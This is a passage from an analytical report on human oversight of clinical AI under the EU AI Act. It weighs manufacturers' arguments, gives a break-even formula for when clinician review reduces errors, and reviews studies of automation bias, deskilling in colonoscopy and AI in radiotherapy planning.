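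The wording was still unclear three months later, when SVDGV asked in a letter whether every single use of a system needs human oversight, and warned that some interruptions of a technical process might themselves create a risk. Carl Zeiss Meditec gave the example of software that measures the volume of brain regions on an MRI scan. The software ideally finishes before the radiologist opens the patient's file, so Zeiss asked whether it is enough that the radiologist can review the result, or whether someone must oversee the calculation itself. Watching the calculation would be pointless, because the radiologist has nothing to judge until it finishes. Checking the result before diagnosis is live supervision in the sense that matters to the patient.

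### How much the manufacturers' interest matters

Manufacturers have money at stake in this argument. COCIR concluded in the same 2021 paper that AI in healthcare needed no new regulatory framework. An exemption from oversight rules would save its members design work and paperwork, and a device that needs no supervisor is easier to sell to a short-staffed hospital.

But live supervision can suit manufacturers too. The hospital pays the supervisor, and a company can describe its product as assistance for an expert who remains responsible, as CADS more or less does. So manufacturers don't always have a commercial interest in removing the human, and an argument for removing the human can be sound whether or not it serves their interests.

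The lack of examples is a better reason for doubt. Manufacturers receive complaints and incident reports from many hospitals, so they should be well placed to find cases in which an override or a stop injured someone. But COCIR's robot example is hypothetical, and neither MedTech Europe's statements on oversight nor the four companies' comments describe an injured patient. Such cases may exist, since hospitals probably don't record most wrongful overrides as incidents. These documents establish that live supervision could reduce safety, but not how often it does.

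### Attention, lost practice and blame

Other arguments against relying on live supervision don't depend on the manufacturers' position. One is that people find it hard to stay alert for rare errors. If a radiologist checks 40 scans a day and the software gets 1 in 200 wrong, the radiologist sees an error about once every five working days. If the software improves to 1 error in 2,000, the radiologist sees one about every ten weeks, and in the meantime finds that checking has achieved nothing. Experiments on automation bias can show how much attention suffers. If it suffers badly, the supervisor becomes less useful as the software improves and the remaining errors become more surprising.

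An inattentive supervisor does not necessarily make patients less safe, though, because someone who approves everything catches no errors but also spoils no correct outputs. The supervisor does harm when the hospital relies on them and drops another safeguard, such as a second reader or a monthly audit. For example, a supervisor who catches 10% of errors may be worse than none if management believes the figure is 90%.

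Automation can also erode the skill that supervision depends on. COCIR, citing Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of automation*, concedes that automation sometimes leads to deskilling, or requires more training and more highly skilled people than the work did before. In radiotherapy, the problem would develop slowly. Oncologists who have outlined thousands of tumours by hand might be good at judging the software's drafts when it is first introduced. Ten years later, many of their colleagues may have drawn very few outlines themselves, yet they would have to recognise the difficult cases in which the software fails, and take over the whole task if it breaks down.

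This means a six-month trial with experienced clinicians could find that supervision works well, but the result might not hold for the next generation. It is also a reason not to simply remove the supervisor, because a department with no practised staff can't easily withdraw a faulty system. Regular manual work would help with both problems, though it would take some time. COCIR proposes training, and mentions a curriculum on AI that the European federation of medical physicists was preparing.

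A nominal supervisor is also the obvious person to blame for an error, because they signed the output, even if the hospital allowed them only ten seconds per case. If CADS's software proposed a slightly wrong position for a piece of broken skull and neither specialist noticed, an investigator might record that two qualified people approved the plan and end the investigation there. The manufacturer would then have less reason to correct the software, and the error could recur at another hospital.

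The objection is partly about fairness to clinicians, but it also concerns patients, since blaming the wrong person delays fixing the fault. Fear of blame could also lead some clinicians to override correct outputs to show that they had exercised judgement, and others to accept doubtful ones because agreeing with an approved device seems easier to defend. The German Medical Association's view that doctors must answer for the AI's recommendations would be much more reasonable if hospitals also had to show that the doctor could have acted differently. Hospitals could start by recording how much time the doctor had and what the screen displayed.

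### The conditional view

On the conditional view, live supervision helps only where the supervisor has knowledge, time, authority and practical means to intervene. This draws on both camps, since it adds the authority that the signatories of the *Stakeholder joint statement on access to innovative healthcare* asked for to COCIR's own conditions for a human in the loop. A hospital can check each condition before it relies on a supervisor:

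- Knowledge: staff could review a set of past cases that includes known AI errors. If they miss most of them with no patient waiting, they will probably miss them in practice. They also need information that the AI's mistake has not contaminated, such as the original scan or a note about how the nurse drew the blood.
- Time: the calculation is often simple. A technologist who faces 600 results an hour has six seconds for each. If the software releases 95% by rule and holds back 30, the technologist has two minutes for each of those, but no live supervision covers the other 570.
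- Authority: formal permission is not enough if using it is costly. A junior doctor who can accept a plan with one click, but must write a justification and telephone a consultant to reject it, will probably accept too many.
- Practical means: the hospital needs another way to do the work. An oncologist who rejects an outline may need an hour to draw a new one, and will be reluctant to do so with eight patients waiting.

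Zeiss's brain software shows why a hospital has to test these conditions rather than assume them. In SVDGV's letter, the company says that radiologists can judge the result by comparing the marked regions with the visible anatomy, and need no specific training to do so. That seems plausible for a badly misplaced boundary. But the company also says that radiologists rarely measure these volumes by hand because they lack the time. They may well not notice by eye that a volume is 6% too large, which could matter when a doctor is tracking a disease over several years.

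Sometimes the patient meets the conditions best. COCIR describes a patient with Parkinson's disease who uses software that calculates doses and chooses a lower dose for the day, accepting more tremor in return for clearer thinking. The patient would know more than a doctor reviewing the dose from a clinic about what the day requires and how the drug feels, and has time to choose, the authority to do so, and a setting to change. The same patient might be a poor judge of whether the algorithm had miscalculated, so the conditions have to match the particular kind of error or decision.

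The conditional view overlaps with the hospital's duties under Article 26 of the Act, but the two differ when a hospital fails to meet those duties. The Act requires the hospital to correct the failure, whereas on the conditional view there may be little reason to insist on live supervision for the affected task.

### When a hospital cannot meet the conditions

A hospital that lacks one of the conditions could hire or train staff, slow the system down, or restrict it to patients for whom supervisors can recognise its errors. It could use selective referral, so that staff spend their time on the uncertain cases. It could also rely on other checks instead of live supervision, or not use the system at all. The worst choice is probably to keep a supervisor who cannot supervise effectively and treat the risk as solved.

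Choosing between them requires comparing the options that are realistically available. In a hypothetical clinic with no radiologist, general staff miss 30 of every 100 fractures. An AI alone would miss 12, and an AI supervised by a radiologist would miss 8. If a rule allowed the clinic to use the AI only with a radiologist, the clinic would still miss 30, because there is no radiologist to hire. Places with the fewest specialists may have the most to gain from clinical AI, but they are also the least able to supervise it.

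For such places, developers could design and test systems to work safely without constant clinician attention. They would have to measure how the system performs on its own, in hospitals similar to the ones that will use it. A trial at a university hospital where experts corrected the output would be weak evidence of how the system would perform at the clinic in the example. But a clinic without a radiologist may also lack anyone to validate the system locally or notice drift, so the manufacturer or a regional hospital would need to do this.

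Ada Health's symptom checker is already in this position. According to SVDGV's letter, people use the app at home, with no clinician watching, to learn what might explain their symptoms and how urgently they need care. If they report signs of a heart attack, for example, the app stops its questions and tells them to seek help, although they can choose to continue. The company tests each new version on many clinical cases before release. It asked whether Article 14 requires it to be able to monitor and correct every assessment, and proposed that passing a third-party device assessment should count as compliance with the article's first three paragraphs.

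Monitoring every assessment would turn a cheap app into a staffed telephone service, which might be safer but would probably reach far fewer people. Still, Ada's proposal goes too far, because testing before sale can't show how a frightened user will answer the questions, or whether advice that seemed sound in testing will lead people to wait too long. If nobody can supervise the app live, the company needs stronger evidence about what happens to users afterwards.

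The law also limits when hospitals can remove people from decisions. COCIR notes that Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similar effects on a person, with limited exceptions. The article also requires safeguards, including a right to human intervention, which COCIR says must be qualified and able to detect unfair outcomes. A hospital may therefore have to provide a competent human for some decisions even where live supervision does not improve accuracy.

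### Where the positions part

The condition *c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*) compared the errors that supervisors correct with the correct outputs that they spoil. It can be extended to harm. Let *H* be the average harm from an AI error that nobody corrects in time, *S* the average harm from a wrongful override, and *d* the average harm per case from delays and badly timed stops. Supervision then makes patients safer only if

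*c* × *e* × *H* > *w* × (1 − *e*) × *S* + *d*.

With the same invented figures as before (2% AI errors, 60% of them corrected, 1% of correct outputs spoilt), and with *H* at 10 units of harm and *S* at 4, supervision prevents 0.12 units per case and causes about 0.04 through wrongful overrides. It is therefore worthwhile as long as delays and stops add less than about 0.08. If better validation cuts the AI's errors to 0.5%, supervision prevents only 0.03 units and still causes about 0.04, so it does net harm even if delays and stops add none.

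The positions differ over what these quantities are in practice:

- Error detection (*c*). Defenders of the duty expect clinicians to catch errors because they know things about the patient that the software does not. Critics expect attention to fade, and plausible errors to get through.
- Wrongful overrides (*w* and *S*). Defenders regard the override as an option that clinicians will use with judgement. Critics reply that even a low rate of mistaken overrides does more harm than good once a system is accurate enough.
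- The cost of stopping (*d*). COCIR and MedTech Europe worry about an operator who interrupts a device at the wrong moment. Defenders answer that the manufacturer has to design a safe stop, so the question is whether it can do so for a given device, and what happens to the patient while the device is off.
- The adequacy of other checks (*e* and *H*). Oversight before use can lower the number of errors, and oversight after use can lower the harm from each one if somebody finds it soon enough. COCIR considers existing device law, with its reviews after sale, sufficient. Defenders point to the errors that remain and to irreversible harm.

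## Whether clinicians catch AI errors without spoiling correct outputs

Researchers have begun to measure how many AI errors supervisors correct and how many correct outputs they spoil, mostly by showing doctors simulated patients or written cases along with an AI's advice. The results are easier to interpret with a benchmark for how good a supervisor needs to be.

### The error rate at which review breaks even

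After review, the remaining errors are the ones the supervisor missed plus the ones the supervisor introduced. With *e* again as the AI's error rate, *c* as the share of errors corrected and *w* as the share of correct outputs spoilt, the final error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

Review helps only if this is smaller than *e*, which is the earlier condition. Solved for *e*, it becomes

*e* > *w* / (*c* + *w*).

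The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. Review reduces errors overall when the AI's error rate is above it and adds errors when the rate is below it.

For example, a supervisor who corrects 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct outputs reduces errors overall only if the AI gets more than about 3.2% of its outputs wrong (0.02 / 0.62). If the AI gets 5% wrong, the supervisor misses errors in 2% of all outputs and introduces them in another 1.9%, so the error rate falls to 3.9%. If the AI gets only 1% wrong, the same supervisor misses errors in 0.4% of all outputs but introduces them in almost 2%, so the error rate rises to about 2.4%.

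The break-even rate depends only on the ratio of *c* to *w*, which is 30 to 1 in this example. A supervisor would improve on a system that errs once in 1,000 outputs only if the ratio were higher than 999 to 1. A supervisor who caught 60% of that system's errors would have to spoil fewer than about 6 in every 10,000 correct outputs.

In practice, supervisors who catch more of the AI's errors also tend to reject more of its correct outputs, because suspicion makes them reject more of both. A training course that raises the number of errors caught may therefore bring no overall benefit, if the extra wrong rejections offset it. If attention fades when errors are rare, an experiment in which half of the AI's outputs are wrong will make supervisors seem more watchful than they would be with a system that is rarely wrong.

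Weighting errors by harm (*H* for an uncorrected AI error, *S* for a wrongful override) and ignoring delays changes the break-even rate to *wS* / (*cH* + *wS*). Suppose the laboratory's software makes 10 errors in 1,000 potassium results. Each error hides a dangerous value and counts as 10 units of harm, while a wrongful override leads only to a repeat blood test and counts as 1. Without review, the harm is 100 units. The same supervisor leaves 4 errors and adds about 20 needless repeats, for a total of about 60 units. Review therefore more than doubles the number of errors but reduces the harm by about 40%.

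Weighting errors by harm can also show that review makes patients less safe. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, each causing 1 unit of harm, while a wrongful override causes 3, perhaps because it delays treatment the patient needs. If review leaves 20 of the system's errors uncaught and adds 19 wrongful overrides, total errors fall from 50 to 39, but harm rises from 50 units to 77. A study that only counts errors can therefore wrongly conclude that review makes patients safer, or that it makes them less safe.

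### An intensive-care simulation

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) measured how often doctors reject good and bad AI advice. The study used a simulated intensive-care room at Imperial College London with a mannequin, a bedside monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse. Each of 38 intensive-care doctors saw six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor prescribed hourly doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure.

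A screen then showed a recommended dose. The doctors believed it came from an AI, but the researchers had written it. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were extreme over- or underdoses. The doctors could revise their own prescription, and they said whether they would stop a machine from automatically giving the recommended dose.

Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure includes cases where the doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion, on the assumption that the colleague would probably have rejected the dose.

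If *c* is 92% and *w* is 29%, the break-even error rate is about 24%, so an AI would have to get almost one dose in four wrong before a doctor's review was worth having. Using the stricter 83% for *c* raises the break-even rate to about 26%. The 92% and 29% are not quite comparable, because the 92% includes requests for help and the 29% does not, although doctors also asked for help in 36% of the safe trials.

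This calculation greatly overstates the harm done by the overrides. Sepsis has no single correct dose, and the doctors' own prescriptions varied widely before they saw any advice. A doctor who rejects a safe dose may well choose another safe one, leaving the patient no worse off. Only rejections that lead to a worse dose should count towards *w*. If one rejection in ten did so, *w* would be 2.9% and the break-even rate would fall to about 3%. Festor and colleagues did not measure that share, which would be difficult without agreement on the right dose. Rejecting 29% of correct potassium results would be much more worrying, because a potassium level has only one true value.

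The figure for *c* may also be too high. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their extreme definition of an unsafe dose could overstate how likely doctors are to stop one. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, the doctors had unlimited time, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on current patients. A tired doctor whose AI has been right for six months would probably catch fewer errors, especially if the dose was only moderately wrong.

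Doctors can also reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. They changed their own prescription in 46% of all trials after seeing the AI's dose. Noradrenaline prescriptions changed by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after an unsafe recommendation, compared with 0.01 after a safe one. Some doctors may have rejected an unsafe dose but still prescribed one closer to it than they had first intended, which a count of rejections would not show.

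The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which gave usable data for 19 of them. They looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at its explanations or go back more often to the chart and the monitor. They seem to have noticed that the dose was strange without investigating why. That is enough to catch a tenfold overdose, but catching a less obvious error might require checking the chart again.

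In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors gave in and accepted a dangerous dose. Junior doctors also asked for a second opinion much more often than senior ones (70% compared with 28%), so a hospital with no senior doctor available at night would lose some of the protection that the 92% figure depends on.

### Physicians given wrong advice

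Other experiments have planted errors in the output of real language models, which generate text such as a suggested diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult their usual resources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

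Three physicians scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Only half of the flawed-advice group's cases contained errors, so if those errors did not affect the other cases, they probably lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared, twice the average difference. Participants did not have to use the AI, but about 70% in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

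The trial shows that bad AI advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training to be critical of it. Because the trial had no group without AI, it doesn't show how much worse physicians did with bad advice than they would have done alone. Some of the 14-point difference may have come from correct advice helping the control group, rather than from wrong advice harming the other group. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, likewise concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single studies or limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

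*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested for harm more directly by comparing pathologists' judgements before and after they saw the AI's advice. The pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, and an estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI's advice and moved their estimate to the other side of the threshold. This corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38, so by this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good.

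The 38 cases are about 7% of the 560 assessments, a share the researchers call the automation bias rate. But the 560 include cases in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, and so could not have misled the expert. Experts must therefore have given way in more than 7% of the cases in which the AI contradicted their correct judgement. A hospital estimating *c* needs that higher figure.

### Clinicians with AI, and the AI alone

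Supervision is worthwhile only if clinician and AI together do better than the AI alone. An early trial of language models suggested that they might not. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine access to GPT-4 and left others with conventional resources. According to Sánchez, the physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

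Later trials found better results for physicians working with AI, but did not show that the physician added anything to the AI. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises two of them. In a 2025 trial on decisions about patient care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial, Everett and colleagues tested the AI as either the first or the second opinion. Both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither was shown to be superior to the AI alone. This does not mean that the physicians made the AI's answers worse, since a trial of ordinary size can miss a modest benefit.

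A newer study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), reports enough detail to calculate *c* and *w*. In it, 46 physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, an AI that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

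For a physician who wants help, this is a clear success. A hospital deciding whether the AI needs a supervisor has to compare the final answers with the AI's own, and the published counts make this possible:

| Across 736 decisions | AI answer wrong (92) | AI answer right (644) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 92 errors | 0 errors | 92 (12.5%) |
| Physician's final answer after seeing the AI | 61 errors | 67 errors | 128 (17.4%) |

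The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, so *c* was about 34%. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where the AI was right, so *w* was about 10%. These rates give a break-even error rate of about 24%, and the AI's actual error rate was only about half that. The physicians did better with the AI than without it, but the AI would have done better without them. (The break-even rate matches the one from the intensive-care simulation by coincidence, and it is more meaningful here because each question had one best answer.)

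In 61 of the 67 spoilt answers, the physician had started with a wrong answer and kept it although the AI gave the right one. A supervisor who reviews a finished output without first committing to an answer might reject fewer correct outputs, but might also catch fewer errors.

Physicians would find it harder to improve on a better AI. The AI in this part of the study used Llama 4. With the stronger GPT-5, the same search system answered 93% of a larger set of similar questions correctly. If physicians caught the same share of its errors and spoiled the same share of its correct answers as they did with Llama 4, they would raise its error rate from 7% to about 14%.

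However, these results are weak grounds for removing physicians from real care. A written case contains every fact needed to answer it, so clinicians cannot use facts that the software lacks. The experiments mainly show that physicians who are given the same text as a good AI and disagree with it are wrong more often than right.

Trials with real patients include this outside knowledge, but they often don't test the AI alone. The largest that Sánchez describes is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which randomised about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, so the extra detection did not come with more missed cancers. The trial is strong evidence for using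 AI and radiologists together instead of radiologists alone, but it does not show how many cancers the AI would have found by itself, or how many of its correct findings the radiologists dismissed.

In the randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists read lung samples with and without an AI. The AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. AI help improved the pathologists' diagnoses more often than it worsened them. But pathologists who corrected half of the AI's errors would be more accurate than the AI alone only if they spoiled fewer than 60 of its 5,144 correct predictions, or about 1.2%. Some specialists may be that good, particularly if they override the AI only when the evidence on the slide is plain, but a hospital would need to measure this before assuming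 it.

### Whether clinicians lose the skill to supervise

Even if clinicians supervise well today, they may get worse at it once the AI does most of a task. Colonoscopy is a good place to look for this decline because it has an established measure of doctors' skill, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). An AI can mark possible growths on the video while the doctor moves the camera, but the doctor still has to notice any growths it misses.

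Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The AI then switched on automatically on some days and off on others, as part of a separate trial. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 done without it in the following three months. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

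A fall of six percentage points in three months is alarming, but the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, with and without AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking for growths, which might have shown whether they were.

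The patients were also slightly younger after the AI arrived, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex, though unrecorded differences between the patients could still have contributed to it. Detection fell most at the two centres where it had started highest. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, because rates that are unusually high in one three-month period tend to be closer to average in the next. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

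The colonoscopies with AI are also a reason for caution. In the same later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which is below the 28.4% that they had achieved before the AI arrived. If the doctors had lost skill and nothing else had changed, the AI must have made up for only part of the loss. It is at least as plausible that crowded lists or different patients lowered detection in all colonoscopies, with and without AI. (The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be chance.)

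In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had the AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a substitute for the adenoma detection rate that needs no laboratory test.

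| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the AI, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. A modest loss of skill is therefore possible, but a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate (a 31% fall in the odds) looks unlikely.

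The two studies don't strictly contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. That would be more reassuring for a department whose AI is down for several months than for one whose AI fails for an afternoon. Inexperienced doctors may also have improved through practice, which could hide a loss, and some of them did fewer than 30 colonoscopies after the AI was removed.

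If the Polish result is real, a doctor who uses AI on Monday and works without it on Tuesday may perform worse on Tuesday than a doctor who has never used it. A trial that compares the two days would then exaggerate the AI's benefit, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect some colonoscopy trials have done.

The remedy usually proposed is regular practice without AI. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled "AI-off" periods, in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without AI. They also argue that some loss of practice is harmless, because doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) borrow from aviation, where pilots keep up their manual flying and train regularly in simulators. They propose a minimum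 amount of unaided practice, unannounced breaks from AI, and simulations in which the AI fails.

These proposals are sensible, but neither group tested them, and the Polish study gives a reason to doubt the simplest version. Its doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. If they lost skill anyway, frequent unaided work was not enough to prevent it, and practice might also need feedback, such as a review of the growths that the doctor missed. If they did not lose skill, the study gives no support for the remedy. Budzyń and colleagues, replying to letters about the study, described it as hypothesis-generating and called for careful trials.

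If the AI helps, unaided practice also means that some patients go without that help. For work on images or written cases, a hospital can avoid this by having clinicians practice on stored cases with known answers. This would also measure each clinician's unaided accuracy, which hospitals that rely on supervision should know anyway. Recorded colonoscopy videos can test whether a doctor notices a growth, but not how well the doctor moves the camera to find it.

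### Explanations, training and more time

In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argued that clinicians' vigilance is unreliable and that AI systems should be designed to support it. Developers have most often tried to provide this support with explanations meant to show clinicians why the AI reached its answer.

The results for explanations are discouraging. In the intensive-care simulation, doctors paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was dangerous. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.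 An explanation that raises agreement with both right and wrong answers lowers *w* but also lowers *c*.

Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study shows this trade-off most clearly. Physicians judged whether each source that CORA cited supported its answer. When they had started with a wrong answer and CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they thought a source supported it, and in 34% if they did not. When they had started with the right answer and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported CORA's answer, and in 23 of 25 if they did not.

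The citations were still useful overall, because CORA was right more often when its sources seemed to support it. The danger is the minority of cases in which a wrong answer comes with a convincing source. The numbers are small, and physicians may have judged a source supportive because they already found the answer persuasive. Even so, a hospital shouldn't assume that checking the citation is enough to verify the answer.

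The effect of training is difficult to assess from the Pakistani trial because every participant had taken the course. Physicians without it might have scored even lower on the flawed cases. A trial would have to randomise the training and count both the errors physicians caught and the correct answers they rejected, since a course that only made physicians more suspicious could raise both.

A warning about the specific case may work better than general training. In a randomised trial reported in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a rating from three other language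 models with a red, amber or green light. Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 points.

This is promising, but the physicians may not have become more vigilant. Three other models had in effect already checked the advice, and the physicians could simply have followed the lights. That may still protect patients well, as long as the models don't all miss the same errors. If they do, a green light beside a wrong answer could be as misleading as CORA's convincing citations. To tell whether physicians were more vigilant or just followed the lights, researchers would have to report how physicians behaved when the light was wrong.

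Another common suggestion is to force a delay, for instance by locking the "accept" button for 30 seconds. None of the experiments above tested this, but some suggest that extra time alone would do little. The intensive-care doctors were under no time pressure and still failed to stop 17% of the dangerous doses. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often pathologists abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one, although it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Extra time might therefore make such errors smaller without making them less frequent.

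Making clinicians commit to their own answer first is a stronger measure than delay, but the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this for every question and still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI wrongly contradicted it. A possible reason, according to Sánchez, is that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biased thinking does, and that efforts to correct the biases alone have had inconsistent results. A doctor who doesn't know that a drug can cause a particular rash won't learn it by waiting half a minute for a button to unlock. For the technologist with 600 potassium results an hour, the same delay on each result would add five hours of waiting to every hour of work.

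## Supervision of AI in radiotherapy treatment planning

Staff who check radiotherapy plans work under better conditions than a technologist facing 600 potassium results an hour. They usually have hours or days, they can look at the same scan the software used, and they can send a poor draft back. Radiotherapy planning therefore tests live supervision under favourable conditions.

### From the scan to the beam

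The *Position Statement on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Radiation Oncology* (2024) from Ireland's national cancer programme (NCCP) describes the usual pathway. An oncologist first decides with the patient whether to treat. Staff then take a CT scan, sometimes with an MRI or PET scan. Next, someone outlines the target (the tumour plus nearby tissue that may hold stray cancer cells) and the organs at risk, such as the bladder and rectum.

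A planner sets goals, such as a full dose to the target and an upper limit for the rectum. Optimisation software then searches for the beam angles, shapes and strengths that come closest to meeting them. An oncologist and a physicist review the plan, and staff check the machine, before the patient receives the dose, often over several weeks.

AI can now take part at almost every step, as *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (2026), a review of the field, describes.

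| Step | What AI may do | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Clean up the image, or create a synthetic CT from an MRI | Reject the image and scan again |
| Outlining | Draw the target and the organs | Edit the outline or redraw it |
| Dose optimisation | Predict an achievable dose, or produce a whole plan | Change the goals, or plan by hand |
| Plan approval | Flag unusual outlines or doses | Approve the plan or send it back |
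| Machine checks | Look for anomalies in test results | Investigate, and delay the first session |
| Delivery | Compare the delivered dose with the plan | Reposition the patient, stop the beam or order a new plan |

Outlining is the most established of these uses. According to the NCCP, public and private centres in Ireland already use AI widely for outlining, and AI can save more than 50 to 70% of the time, depending on the part of the body. The programme adds that AI is quickly making manual outlining obsolete. That would leave oncologists with less of the practice they need to judge an outline drafted by AI.

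Plan approval counts as live supervision even though the software has finished running, because the patient has not yet received any radiation. Rejecting a plan takes staff time and may delay treatment by a few days.

Reviewers can miss errors in the AI's outlines of the organs when they approve a plan. They look at the dose on the scan and at a dose-volume histogram, a graph of how much of each organ receives at least a given dose. The software calculates this graph from the outlines. If the AI left out the lowest two centimetres of the rectum, the graph omits the dose to that part, and the plan may look safer than it is. A reviewer can find this error only by comparing the outline with the scan.

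### How preferences changed when patients were waiting

McIntosh and colleagues ran an early test of how oncologists choose between AI and human plans, at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto. UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), the hospital network's own account, describes the design. The researchers trained an algorithm on the plans of 99 past prostate cancer patients. For each new patient, the algorithm found the most similar past patients and inferred a plan from theirs, while a radiation therapist made one in the usual way. The treating oncologist compared the two plans without knowing which was which.

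*AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021) reports that the study had two phases of 50 patients each. Patients in the first phase had already finished treatment, so the oncologist's choice of plan did not affect them. Those in the second were about to start, and the hospital treated them with the plan the oncologist chose.

Over both phases, the oncologists considered 89% of the AI plans acceptable and preferred the AI plan in 72% of cases. They preferred it for 83% of the past patients but only 61% of the patients awaiting treatment. AI also cut planning from 118 hours to 47.

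Open prejudice against AI can't explain the drop, because nobody told the oncologists which plan came from the algorithm, although some may have recognised its style. Tom Purdie, one of the researchers, told Borfitz that the two plans were often different but equally good, and that the doctors then seemed to choose the kind of plan they had used before. That is plausible, but the study can't distinguish habit from greater care, since an oncologist who knows that a patient will receive the dose may look harder at a hot spot beside the bladder.

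The two phases also involved different patients, although the groups were similar. A rough calculation, counting each patient as one independent choice, gives a range of about 5 to 39 percentage points for the true drop.

The comparison had no independent standard for which plan was better, so the drop in preference should not be counted as wrongful overrides. The drop does show that choices in a simulation can be a poor guide to choices in a clinic. This is a problem for most of the experiments on AI advice, which used written cases or mannequins.

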